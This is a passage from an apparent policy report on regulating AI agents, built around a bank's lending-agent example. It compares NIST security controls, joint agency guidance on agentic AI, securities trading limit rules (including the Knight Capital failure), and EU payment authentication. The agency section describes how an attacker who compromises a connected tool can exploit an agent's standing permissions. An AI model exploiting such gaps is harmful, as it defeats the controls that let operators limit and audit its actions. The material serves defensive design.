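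For a payout of 4,800 euros, the control on audit records requires an entry showing a payment instruction, its time, the payment system, the agent as its source, whether it succeeded, and the identities of the agent and the customer. This is more specific than the AI Act's logging rule for credit scoring. But the entry doesn't have to show why the agent paid. If the customer had submitted a forged payslip, the bank would also want the document and the version of the model that read it. Another control, AU-2, lets the organisation choose which types of event to log, so a bank could log every payout without logging the identity checks that should come first.

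The reference monitor is the control in the catalogue closest to a runtime guarantee. Its conditions, which include complete mediation, are almost the same as those the US Air Force's advisers set out in 1972. No baseline includes this control, so an organisation has it only by choice or because someone else requires it.

Organisations can also adjust the baselines, for example by replacing a control with an equivalent one and recording the reason. Before a federal agency's system goes into operation, a senior official reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. A control in SP 800-53 may be a hard limit, but deciding whether to use it is still part of risk management.

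For wrongful rejections, which access controls can't prevent, the AI framework is more relevant than the catalogue, even though its requirements are softer.

### How an assessor checks a control

SP 800-53A turns each control into one or more statements that an assessor marks as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". It gives the assessor three methods, which are to examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the mechanism. For access enforcement on the payout, an assessor might proceed as follows:

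- **Examine** the bank's access policy, the list of approved authorisations, the gate's settings and a selection of audit records. This shows whether the bank has authorised payments only up to 5,000 euros and whether the settings match.
- **Interview** the developers and security staff. The assessor might ask who can change the cap and what employees do when a payment fails.
- **Test** the gate on a copy of the system by requesting 5,000 euros, 5,000.01 euros and a payment to a different account, and compare each response with the expected one.

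An assessor can use one method to find what the others missed. Suppose the settings show the right cap and the gate refuses every excessive request in the test. A developer then mentions that failed payments go into a batch file, which the payment system processes overnight without another check. The assessor can now test this second payment path.

Assessors choose how rigorously to apply each method and to how many objects, on a scale from basic to comprehensive. A finding of "satisfied" is therefore weaker evidence after a basic assessment than after a comprehensive one. Some controls also take more judgement to assess than others. An assessor can check whether the record of a test payment contains the required facts, but to assess least privilege, they must decide what access the agent's task needs. The bank may insist that the agent needs a customer's whole transaction history to judge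 affordability, while the assessor thinks three months would be enough.

The AI framework has no comparable assessment procedures. Its companion Playbook offers suggestions that organisations can use according to their needs and interests. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about what would show that the same agent is safe under Measure 2.6, but they are less likely to disagree about whether the gate refused 5,000.01 euros.

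### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST wrote SP 800-53 before companies used language models as agents, and is now working out how its controls should apply to them. The names of these projects recently changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* explains. Documents from before the order keep their old wording.

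The overlays are the project most likely to affect the payout. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance that NIST derives by adapting a baseline. NIST has proposed five, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and developers. The lending agent could come under three of these, since it predicts repayment, generates chat messages and acts through tools.

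An overlay for single agents could settle questions that SP 800-53 leaves to the bank. It might add a reference monitor for any agent that moves money, or list the actions that need a second person's approval. But so far NIST has published only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The single-agent and multi-agent overlays are still proposals.

The agent standards initiative is at an even earlier stage. NIST's AI centre launched it on 17 February 2026 with three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the centre also planned listening sessions on what stops companies adopting AI, including in finance. None of this creates requirements. In October 2026 the centre, now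 called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), whose ten practices are voluntary.

A separate project concerns how a company can know which agent is acting and what that agent may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper released as an initial public draft on 5 February, consists largely of questions for industry, such as how a company might identify its agents. NIST's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments, although NIST has published a summary of those it received.

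In *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists existing technical standards the project may use, including OAuth, a common way for one program to get limited access to another. The firm adds that the project doesn't aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources. The bank's own lending agent would therefore be within the project's scope, but an AI assistant that a customer sends to negotiate a loan probably would not.

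NIST has also published blog posts based on this work. In August 2026 it argued that many of the security problems with agents' identities have troubled identity systems for decades. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a follow-up published in October, discusses how to design systems for managing those identities. These posts may help the bank's engineers, but an assessor can't require the bank to follow them.

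Two November publications have official report numbers but don't impose controls either. A draft that NIST (2026) announced on 9 November classifies attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a final report that mainly records what participants said at a workshop in May.

| Text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final since January 2023; revision in progress |
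| Generative AI profile | Final since July 2024 |
| SP 800-53 and SP 800-53A | Final |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Outline for discussion |
| Overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems | Proposed |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper in draft; NIST is still taking comments |
| Classification of attacks on agents, SP 2400-102 | Initial draft; comments open until 18 December 2026 |
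| Workshop report on incidents, IR 8621 | Final, without requirements |

### What the security agencies advise

Government security agencies have already published more specific advice on agents. The US National Security Agency announced joint guidance on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026), and CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, announced it a day later. The NSA wrote it with partners including the national cyber security centres of Australia (ASD's ACSC), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026).

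*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) begins by recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This advice would rule out the lending agent, which reads people's financial records and pays out loans. But the agencies also recommend safeguards for high-stakes actions, so they presumably expect some organisations to use agents for such actions anyway.

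The agencies recommend giving an agent the minimum access its task requires and preventing it from changing its own permissions. It should receive credentials for especially powerful actions only when it needs them, and a central policy check should verify its identity and authorisation at runtime for each request. In one of their scenarios, a company checks a support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Even without an attacker, the same weakness could let an agent that started in the morning keep paying out 5,000 euros after the bank lowered the cap to 3,000 at noon.

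In another scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits this access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted agent's identity. A log could therefore meet every requirement for audit records and record these actions accurately without revealing the fraud.

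The agencies recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and that no agent carry out a high-impact action without it. Organisations should classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. A loan payout is hard to reverse once the customer has spent the money, which is a good reason to treat it as high-impact. If the agent makes 600,000 payouts a year and an employee takes three minutes to check each one, the checks would take 30,000 hours a year, the work of about 19 full-time employees. The bank could probably afford this, but it would lose part of the benefit of using an agent, and three minutes may not be enough to notice a forged payslip.

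For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This is a probabilistic mitigation, and its value depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If two agents each wrongly approve one in 100 bad payouts and their errors are independent, both will approve about one in 10,000. If they run on the same model, both may accept the same false payslip, and the rate could stay close to one in 100.

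The agencies recommend logging an agent's tool use in a form that people can read, along with changes to its identity and privileges. Agents should run in isolated environments where they can't write to the logs, and a person should have to approve any request to delete log records. The gate on the lending agent's payments fits this arrangement, because the gate, rather than the agent, writes the log. The agencies also want organisations to monitor prompts, memory and the agent's internal reasoning. They concede that this produces very large logs, in which staff may struggle to find anything meaningful.

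The guidance combines deterministic controls, such as deny lists and limits that an agent can't override, with learned filters and second agents that review the first one's work. It doesn't rank them by reliability. It also warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This applies less to a simple payment cap than to the agent as a whole, which is a good reason to put the cap where an assessor can test it separately.

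The agencies describe their guidance as general material, not legal advice. An organisation that ignores it breaks no rule, but might struggle to explain why it did so to a court or supervisor after an incident.

### How voluntary texts become binding

SP 800-53 has the strongest legal backing. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to protect their information systems and comply with certain NIST standards. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to use the controls in SP 800-53, except on national security systems. The Small Business Administration, which lends directly to disaster victims, would have to apply these controls if it ran an AI lending agent. The Act also requires a yearly independent evaluation of each agency's security programme, but it doesn't make the AI Risk Management Framework compulsory.

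The government extends some of these controls to companies through procurement. FedRAMP, its programme for assessing cloud services, has built its security baselines on SP 800-53. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from the same catalogue.

A private bank can do something similar by writing a NIST control into its contract with the supplier of its AI agent. If the contract requires access enforcement and the agent pays out 50,000 euros when the approved limit is 5,000, the bank has a fairly clear claim. A promise to "align with the AI Risk Management Framework" would be much harder to enforce, because the supplier can choose among the subcategories and set its own risk tolerance.

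State laws have mostly treated following NIST's texts as a defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the profile is a set of suggested actions, courts would have to decide what substantial compliance with it means. Banks may seldom need the defence against discrimination claims, because the Act treats a federally insured institution as complying with the discrimination ban if it complies with banking law.

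Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have made NIST's framework a benchmark for a legal duty. As enacted, it required companies using AI for important decisions, including lending, to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the framework or a comparable one. But in 2025 legislators postponed the Act's start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026 while they debated rewriting it, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what a bank in Colorado must do now.

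An older Ohio law, in force since November 2018, names SP 800-53 and SP 800-53A directly. A company whose security programme reasonably conforms to them has a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. This defence could help the bank if an attacker used the lending agent to steal customers' records, but not if the agent paid a customer ten times too much.

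## Trading rules that require hard limits

Since 2011, US stockbrokers have had to use a control much like the lending agent's payment cap. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. A broker without such a control breaks the rule even if no excessive order reaches an exchange. The EU has a similar rule for algorithmic trading. Under both rules, each firm chooses the size of its own limits.

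### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 because trading had become too fast for people to supervise order by order. Some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for the orders but might not know about them until later. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC release that adopted the rule, describes a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

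The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) covers brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their controls must reject orders that exceed the customer's credit limit or the firm's capital limit, fall outside set price or size limits, or look like duplicates. The controls must also block orders for securities the customer may not trade, and orders that would break a rule the broker has to satisfy before entering an order, such as a trading halt.

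A limit on price catches mistakes that a limit on value would miss. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on value would let the wrong one through, but a check against the current market price would reject it.

The SEC infers from the duty to reject orders that a broker's controls must be automated, although the rule doesn't use that word. A broker can only reject an order before it reaches the exchange, and at these speeds only software can do that. The broker must also count orders toward the limit when it enters them, rather than when they execute. The SEC rejected a commenter's suggestion to block further orders only after executed trades exceeded the limit, because a firm can build up a very large exposure before the first execution reports come back.

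The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't delegate them. It can delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it remains responsible for those checks. If the same requirement applied to the lending agent, the bank would have to control the payment cap itself, even if it licensed the agent from a vendor.

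At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

### What the broker decides

Each customer's limit must be "appropriate", which the broker determines from the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. Two brokers could set limits of $10 million and $50 million for the same hedge fund and both comply, if each had done the research and documented it.

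This resembles the EU AI Act's approach to acceptable risk, except that a broker must enforce its limit with a deterministic control. Once the broker's risk management has set a limit of $10 million, software must apply it to each order. A provider that has judged a residual risk acceptable under Article 9 may still rely on training and prompts to keep the risk at that level.

A hard limit can also depend on an estimate. Some trading strategies place many orders and expect only a few to execute, so the SEC lets brokers use a reasonable model to count only part of the value of open orders. Suppose a customer has $40 million of open orders and a credit limit of $5 million. If the broker's model predicts that 5% will execute, the software counts $2 million and lets the customer continue. If prices then move suddenly and half the orders execute, the exposure is $20 million, four times the limit,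 even though the software applied its formula correctly. The SEC says brokers should keep checking such models against what happens, but checks on past orders can't rule out a day when far more orders execute than the model predicted.

The controls also need only be "reasonably designed" to meet these requirements. The SEC chose that standard because a broker for small investors needs different controls from one for high-frequency traders. A control must be able to reject excessive orders, but one bad order that reaches an exchange doesn't automatically put the broker in breach, since a reasonable design might not have prevented it. So even the clearest hard-limit rule in this comparison is not quite a legal guarantee.

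### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. The rule had been in force for over a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault through the firm's systems. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split each customer order, or parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code in SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. It also reused the flag, or order setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the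 new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. When orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, it sent child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already traded.

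In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in 4 million trades for over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because the old code then handled new orders on those servers too.

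Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders checked orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were ordinary, and the error arose when SMARS split them. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point immediately before SMARS sent orders to the market. One such control would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. SMARS had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

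A bank could make the same mistake with its lending agent. Suppose a gate checks that a loan of 4,800 euros is under the cap, and a separate program then turns the approval into a transfer. If that program gets stuck and sends the transfer 100 times, the customer receives 480,000 euros, although the gate checked only one request and was right to approve it. The bank needs a control after the last program that can change or repeat the payment.

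The SEC also found that Knight had not connected its capital limits to the entry of orders. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in total, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. Knight relied on employees watching a screen that showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

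Knight's compliance work had missed both gaps. Its first assessment under the rule largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule requires certification that the controls do comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Knight had also had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the cause but didn't review its controls more widely.

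Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so the threat of another such loss was probably a stronger reason to install the missing controls than the threat of a fine.

Knight was subject to a hard limit and still lost $460 million because it had not installed the limit where the rule required. The case counts against the idea that a mechanism-level rule makes management-based duties unnecessary, but not against hard limits themselves. Somebody still has to study the whole system to find where a control is missing, and the meat and poultry plants did that kind of analysis badly.

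### The EU's more detailed list

The EU's counterpart is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually known as RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and it supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) specifies more of the machinery than the US rule does:

| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 |
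|---|---|---|
| Mispriced or oversized orders | Reject orders outside the firm's price or size limits | Price collars, a maximum order value and a maximum order volume for all financial instruments |
| Runaway orders | Reject apparent duplicates | A limit on messages, and a counter that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions |
| Emergency stop | No express requirement | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
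| Monitoring | Immediate reports of executed trades to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds |
| Overriding a block | No express procedure | Only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances |
| Yearly check | A review and a certificate from the chief executive | A self-assessment that senior management approves, after an internal audit if the firm has an audit function |

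The counter is the EU control most directly aimed at a fault like Knight's. Once it reaches its limit, trading stops until a designated employee switches the system back on. A kill function would have helped less, because it cancels orders that have not yet executed and can't undo the 4 million that had. At Knight's average rate, even an alert within five seconds would have come after about 7,400 executions and $12 million of unwanted positions.

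The regulation also requires a firm to set limits on a new algorithm's prices, order values, positions and number of markets before deploying it. A designated person must review any material change to the live system. Every year the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review new code for its order router.

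As in the United States, the firm sets the limits, based on factors such as its capital, strategy and risk tolerance. It can let a blocked order through only if risk management staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it. That arrangement would suit the lending agent, because two people could approve a single 6,000-euro payout to a good customer without raising the cap for every other loan.

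The yearly self-assessment is management-based, and firms may do it poorly. The UK kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked for both weaknesses and good practice in a sample of firms that trade with their own money. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, compliance varied significantly among the ten firms, and the problems included out-of-date policies.

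### How the EU rules apply to AI

On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor, addressed AI in what it describes as a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. It proposes no separate limits for AI and instead explains how the existing duties apply.

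An AI agent that sets the price, timing or quantity of an order is trading by algorithm, even if a trader has to approve the order before it goes out. A firm therefore can't avoid the mandatory limits by adding an approval step. An agent that only tells a trader about an opportunity is not trading by algorithm, provided that no algorithm takes part in carrying out the trade.

ESMA is also concerned about drift. A firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, and the briefing lists retesting after retraining a machine-learning component as good practice. It warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Nannini and colleagues raise much the same problem about high-risk agents under the AI Act. In trading, however, a price collar outside the model continues to work after the model has drifted. It limits how far the agent's decisions can go wrong before the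 firm notices, though it doesn't improve them.

The expectations about understanding the model are softer and probably harder to meet. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It also wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. A firm could precisely describe the inputs, tools and limits of an agent built on a large language model and still have little idea why the agent bought one share rather than another. ESMA doesn't specify in the briefing how much explanation would be enough.

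ESMA's advice on blocking orders is much more concrete. It distinguishes hard blocks, which RTS 6 requires, from soft blocks, which warn a trader who can then continue. If the trading desk can override a block on its own, ESMA doesn't count it as hard. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones, so firms should apply value and volume limits to both the original (parent) order and the smaller (child) orders. For the lending agent, the equivalent would be a cap on each transfer and a cap on the total paid out under one loan agreement.

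A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets led ESMA and national supervisors to review firms' pre-trade controls, and ESMA then developed this guidance. The law had already required these controls for years, and most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

Unlike credit scoring, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's main technical requirements don't apply to it.

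### The rule that US futures regulators withdrew

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The proposal would have required specific controls, such as maximum order sizes, limits on message rates and systems for cancelling orders. It initially covered trading firms, the clearing firms that guarantee their trades, and exchanges. A 2016 revision reduced these three layers of control to two. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three principles for exchanges instead.

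The principles require an exchange to have rules that prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to subject all electronic orders to pre-trade risk controls, and to notify the CFTC promptly of significant disruptions. They don't specify which controls to use, so an exchange can choose its own as long as they are reasonably designed.

Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman in 2020, argued that detailed rules would not keep up with trading technology and that principles would leave exchanges room to adapt. Exchanges also know their own markets better than the regulator does, and a sensible maximum order in a heavily traded contract could overwhelm a thinly traded one. This argument resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based rules. It has some merit, because a regulator that set the numbers would have to revise them constantly. But Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 show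 that a regulator can require a type of limit and let the firm choose the number.

Some arguments also favored the original proposal. With controls at several points, an exchange's check might catch an error that a trading firm's own controls miss. Examiners know what to look for when a rule lists the required controls. Exchanges may also be reluctant to impose tight limits because they earn fees from the busiest traders. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who dissented from the principles, argued that they largely repeated duties that exchanges already had.

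Much of the opposition to the 2015 proposal was to two provisions that had little to do with order limits. One would have made more trading firms register with the CFTC. The other would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect the firms' source code without a subpoena, and trading firms regard that code as their most valuable secret. The 2016 revision added some protection for the code, but not enough to satisfy the firms.

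Futures trading still had hard limits after the withdrawal. CFTC Regulation 1.73, adopted in 2012, already required clearing firms to set risk-based limits and screen electronic orders against them automatically. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a regulator may prefer not to prescribe every control at every firm, but weaker evidence against mandatory limits themselves, since the CFTC kept some and told exchanges to have others.

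### Why hard limits suit trading

An order to buy shares consists of a few exact facts, including the security, the quantity and usually a price, so software can check it against a limit without interpreting anything. Software can also compare the order with the current prices the exchange publishes, which don't depend on the trader's model. A loan payout can be checked in much the same way against the signed loan agreement. A chat message can only partly be checked this way. Software can confirm that an interest rate in the message matches the contract, but there is no published figure for checking whether a customer will come away with a false impression of the loan.

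A broker can also add up a customer's financial exposure across a hundred orders in different shares and compare the total with the customer's credit limit. An agent with many tools may send a payment, delete a record and email a customer's payslip to the wrong person, and no common unit measures the three together. The bank could limit the number of emails or deletions per day, but one email can do more damage than a thousand others.

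Trading also has an obvious place to put the control. US exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so every order to an exchange has to go through one, and the SEC could make that broker responsible for the control. The lending agent, by contrast, might use a payment system, a customer database, an email account and a program that runs code, each with its own connection. Complete mediation would require a control on every connection, and the bank would have to add another whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

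A firm can enforce one limit across several routes if they all carry the same kind of action. The SEC lets a broker split a customer's $1 million limit among five exchanges, with $200,000 at each, so that the total can't exceed the limit even if the five controls never communicate. The broker can't move an unused allowance from one exchange to another, so the method blocks some harmless orders. A bank with a daily limit of 500,000 euros could similarly give 400,000 to its loan payouts and 100,000 to its refund tool, but it couldn't divide a limit between refunds and emails.

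Another reason to use hard limits in trading is that losses can occur within seconds, before any employee can intervene. Payouts are slower, but a daily review would still come too late. An agent that makes 600,000 payouts a year makes about 68 an hour. If a fault turned every payment of 5,000 euros into one of 50,000, the bank would overpay by roughly 3 million euros each hour. A wrongful rejection may do the applicant real harm, but an employee can often still correct it the next day, so the bank has less reason to accept the errors of a crude automatic rule.

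A hard limit that wrongly blocks a trade tends to do less harm than one that wrongly refuses a loan. The trader can usually correct the order and resubmit it, although a block at the wrong moment may stop a firm from reducing a dangerous position. A loan applicant may be wrongly refused every time they apply.

The payout meets most of these conditions, and some of the agent's other tools meet a few. For instance, the bank can use software to restrict every email the agent sends to the address in the customer's file. This would stop the agent from sending a payslip to a stranger, but not from promising the right customer a loan at the wrong rate.

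## Payment rules that exchange a fixed control for a proven fraud rate

EU payment law requires a fixed control by default but lets payment providers skip it for some payments if they keep their measured fraud rate low enough. Under this control, called strong customer authentication, the customer confirms an online payment with two independent proofs of identity. A broker, by contrast, must check every order against its limits even if it has a perfect record.

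The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details and has applied since September 2019 to banks, card issuers and other payment service providers. It protects customers who pay, so it matters more for an AI agent that shops on a customer's behalf than for the lending agent's payouts.

### Two factors and a linked code

The customer must supply at least two elements from the categories of knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a registered phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that breaking one doesn't make the others less reliable. Independence is harder to achieve when the customer does everything on one phone, so the provider must take precautions, such as running the sensitive software in separate secure environments and checking whether anyone has altered it.

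A successful authentication generates a code that the provider may accept only once. For online purchases and transfers, a rule called dynamic linking also ties the code to one amount and one payee. The provider must make the customer aware of both, and any change to either invalidates the code.

Suppose a customer buys a printer for 120 euros from Shop A. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology for the code, but mentions digital signatures as one option. The customer's phone could hold a secret key, k, that only this phone can use. The bank's app displays the amount and the shop, the customer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone computes

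c = Sign(k; 120 euros, Shop A, n)

where n is a number that the bank uses for this payment only. Before sending the money, the bank's software checks c against the payment order. If malware has changed 120 euros to 1,200, the check fails because the phone signed a message containing 120. It also fails if the malware has replaced Shop A with a thief's account. The thief can't produce a matching signature without k, and can't reuse c because the bank has already accepted a payment with that n.

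This comparison is a deterministic control, which the bank can enforce because it carries out the payment. The identity check is less certain. A fingerprint reader occasionally accepts the wrong person, and the regulation requires only a "very low probability" of this. Dynamic linking also doesn't protect a customer who approves a 120-euro payment to a shop that turns out to be fake.

In a joint report on data from 2022 to 2024, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank concluded that strong authentication had helped reduce fraud, though fraudsters were adapting (EBA, 2025).

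### How a low fraud rate earns an exemption

Authentication also slows customers down, so the regulation exempts some payments. Most exemptions depend on the payment itself, such as whether it is for 30 euros or less. The exemption for transaction risk analysis also depends on the provider's fraud rate, which must be at or below a reference rate. In addition, the payment must not exceed a maximum amount, and a real-time analysis must find no warning signs, such as malware, abnormal spending or an unusual location.

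The annex sets these reference rates:

| Maximum payment | Card payments online | Credit transfers online |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of all unauthorised or fraudulent online payments of one type, divided by the value of all online payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money.

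Suppose the customer's bank handled 200 million euros of online card payments in the past 90 days, and 100,000 euros of that was fraudulent, a fraud rate of 0.05%. Because the printer costs more than 100 euros, the bank needs a rate of 0.06% or less, which the EBA has confirmed is the limit for card payments of up to 250 euros. The bank may therefore skip authentication if its real-time analysis finds nothing wrong. With 140,000 euros of fraud, its rate would be 0.07%, which is low enough to exempt payments of up to 100 euros but too high to start exempting the printer. To exempt a 400-euro payment, the bank would have to keep fraud to 20,000 euros or less.

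The limits tighten as payments grow because each fraud costs more. At the top of each band, the reference rate for cards corresponds to an average fraud loss of 13 cents on a 100-euro payment, 15 cents on 250 euros and 5 cents on 500 euros. Above 500 euros, this exemption isn't available, however low the provider's fraud rate.

A card payment usually involves two providers, the customer's and the shop's. According to the EBA, only the provider that wants to apply the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

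### Monitoring, audit and loss of the exemption

The provider must record its fraudulent and total payments at least every quarter, with separate figures for authenticated payments and for each exemption. Supervisors and the EBA can ask for the results.

At least once a year, an auditor must examine the provider's method, its model and its reported fraud rates. The auditor may work for the provider, but must be operationally independent and have expertise in payments and IT security. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that. The audit has to ensure that the fraud figures are "complete and accurate", so confirming that the provider has a process for calculating them is not enough.

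A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will lower the rate. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in the affected band. A bank at 0.07% would again have to authenticate the printer purchase, but could still exempt payments of up to 100 euros. A provider may resume using the exemption after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence.

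The bank can return to authentication quickly because it must still authenticate any payment that its analysis doesn't classify as low-risk. A rule that let firms remove a control entirely would be much riskier, since a firm might have to rebuild the control just as its losses were rising.

Two quarters is still a long time. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, so a quarterly fraud rate would be useless as the only safeguard in trading. A quarterly rate is more reasonable for card payments because the maximum transaction amount limits each loss and real-time analysis can stop some fraud immediately.

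### Why a fraud rate can support a legal rule

The EU AI Act lets a bank set its own accuracy threshold, and China's standard lets a provider write its own test questions. Under the payment rules, however, a provider can't choose the reference fraud rate or the formula for calculating its own rate. The fraud cases come from real payments, and a customer who loses 120 euros has good reason to report it.

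The provider still has to classify those reports. If it decides a customer did authorise a disputed payment, it avoids a refund and lowers its fraud rate. An auditor therefore needs to check rejected claims as well as the frauds the provider admits.

The overall fraud rate can also be within the limit when the rate for exempted payments is far above it. Suppose a bank authenticates 160 million euros of payments, with 32,000 euros of fraud, and exempts 40 million euros, with 80,000 euros of fraud. The exempted payments have a fraud rate of 0.2%, more than three times the limit for the printer, but the combined rate is 0.056%, so the bank qualifies. The quarterly breakdown would show the difference, but the regulation doesn't set a separate limit for exempted payments.

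Chance affects a small provider's fraud rate more. If the provider handles 1 million euros of card payments in 90 days, five frauds of 120 euros each bring its rate to exactly the 0.06% limit, and a sixth takes it over. Two quarters of data may be fairly weak evidence of whether its controls have become worse.

A regulator could write a similar rule for the lending agent's payouts. Two employees would have to approve each payout unless the bank kept its rate of wrong payouts below a limit, which would be lower for larger loans. The bank could count wrong payouts by comparing each payment with the signed loan agreement. The same approach wouldn't work well for wrongful rejections, because the bank can only estimate how many there are.

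### When an agent pays for the customer

The customer might instead ask an AI agent to find a suitable printer and buy it by Friday for at most 150 euros. This is a standing mandate, an instruction that lets the agent pay later without asking again. It is hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because the customer doesn't yet know the shop or the exact price.

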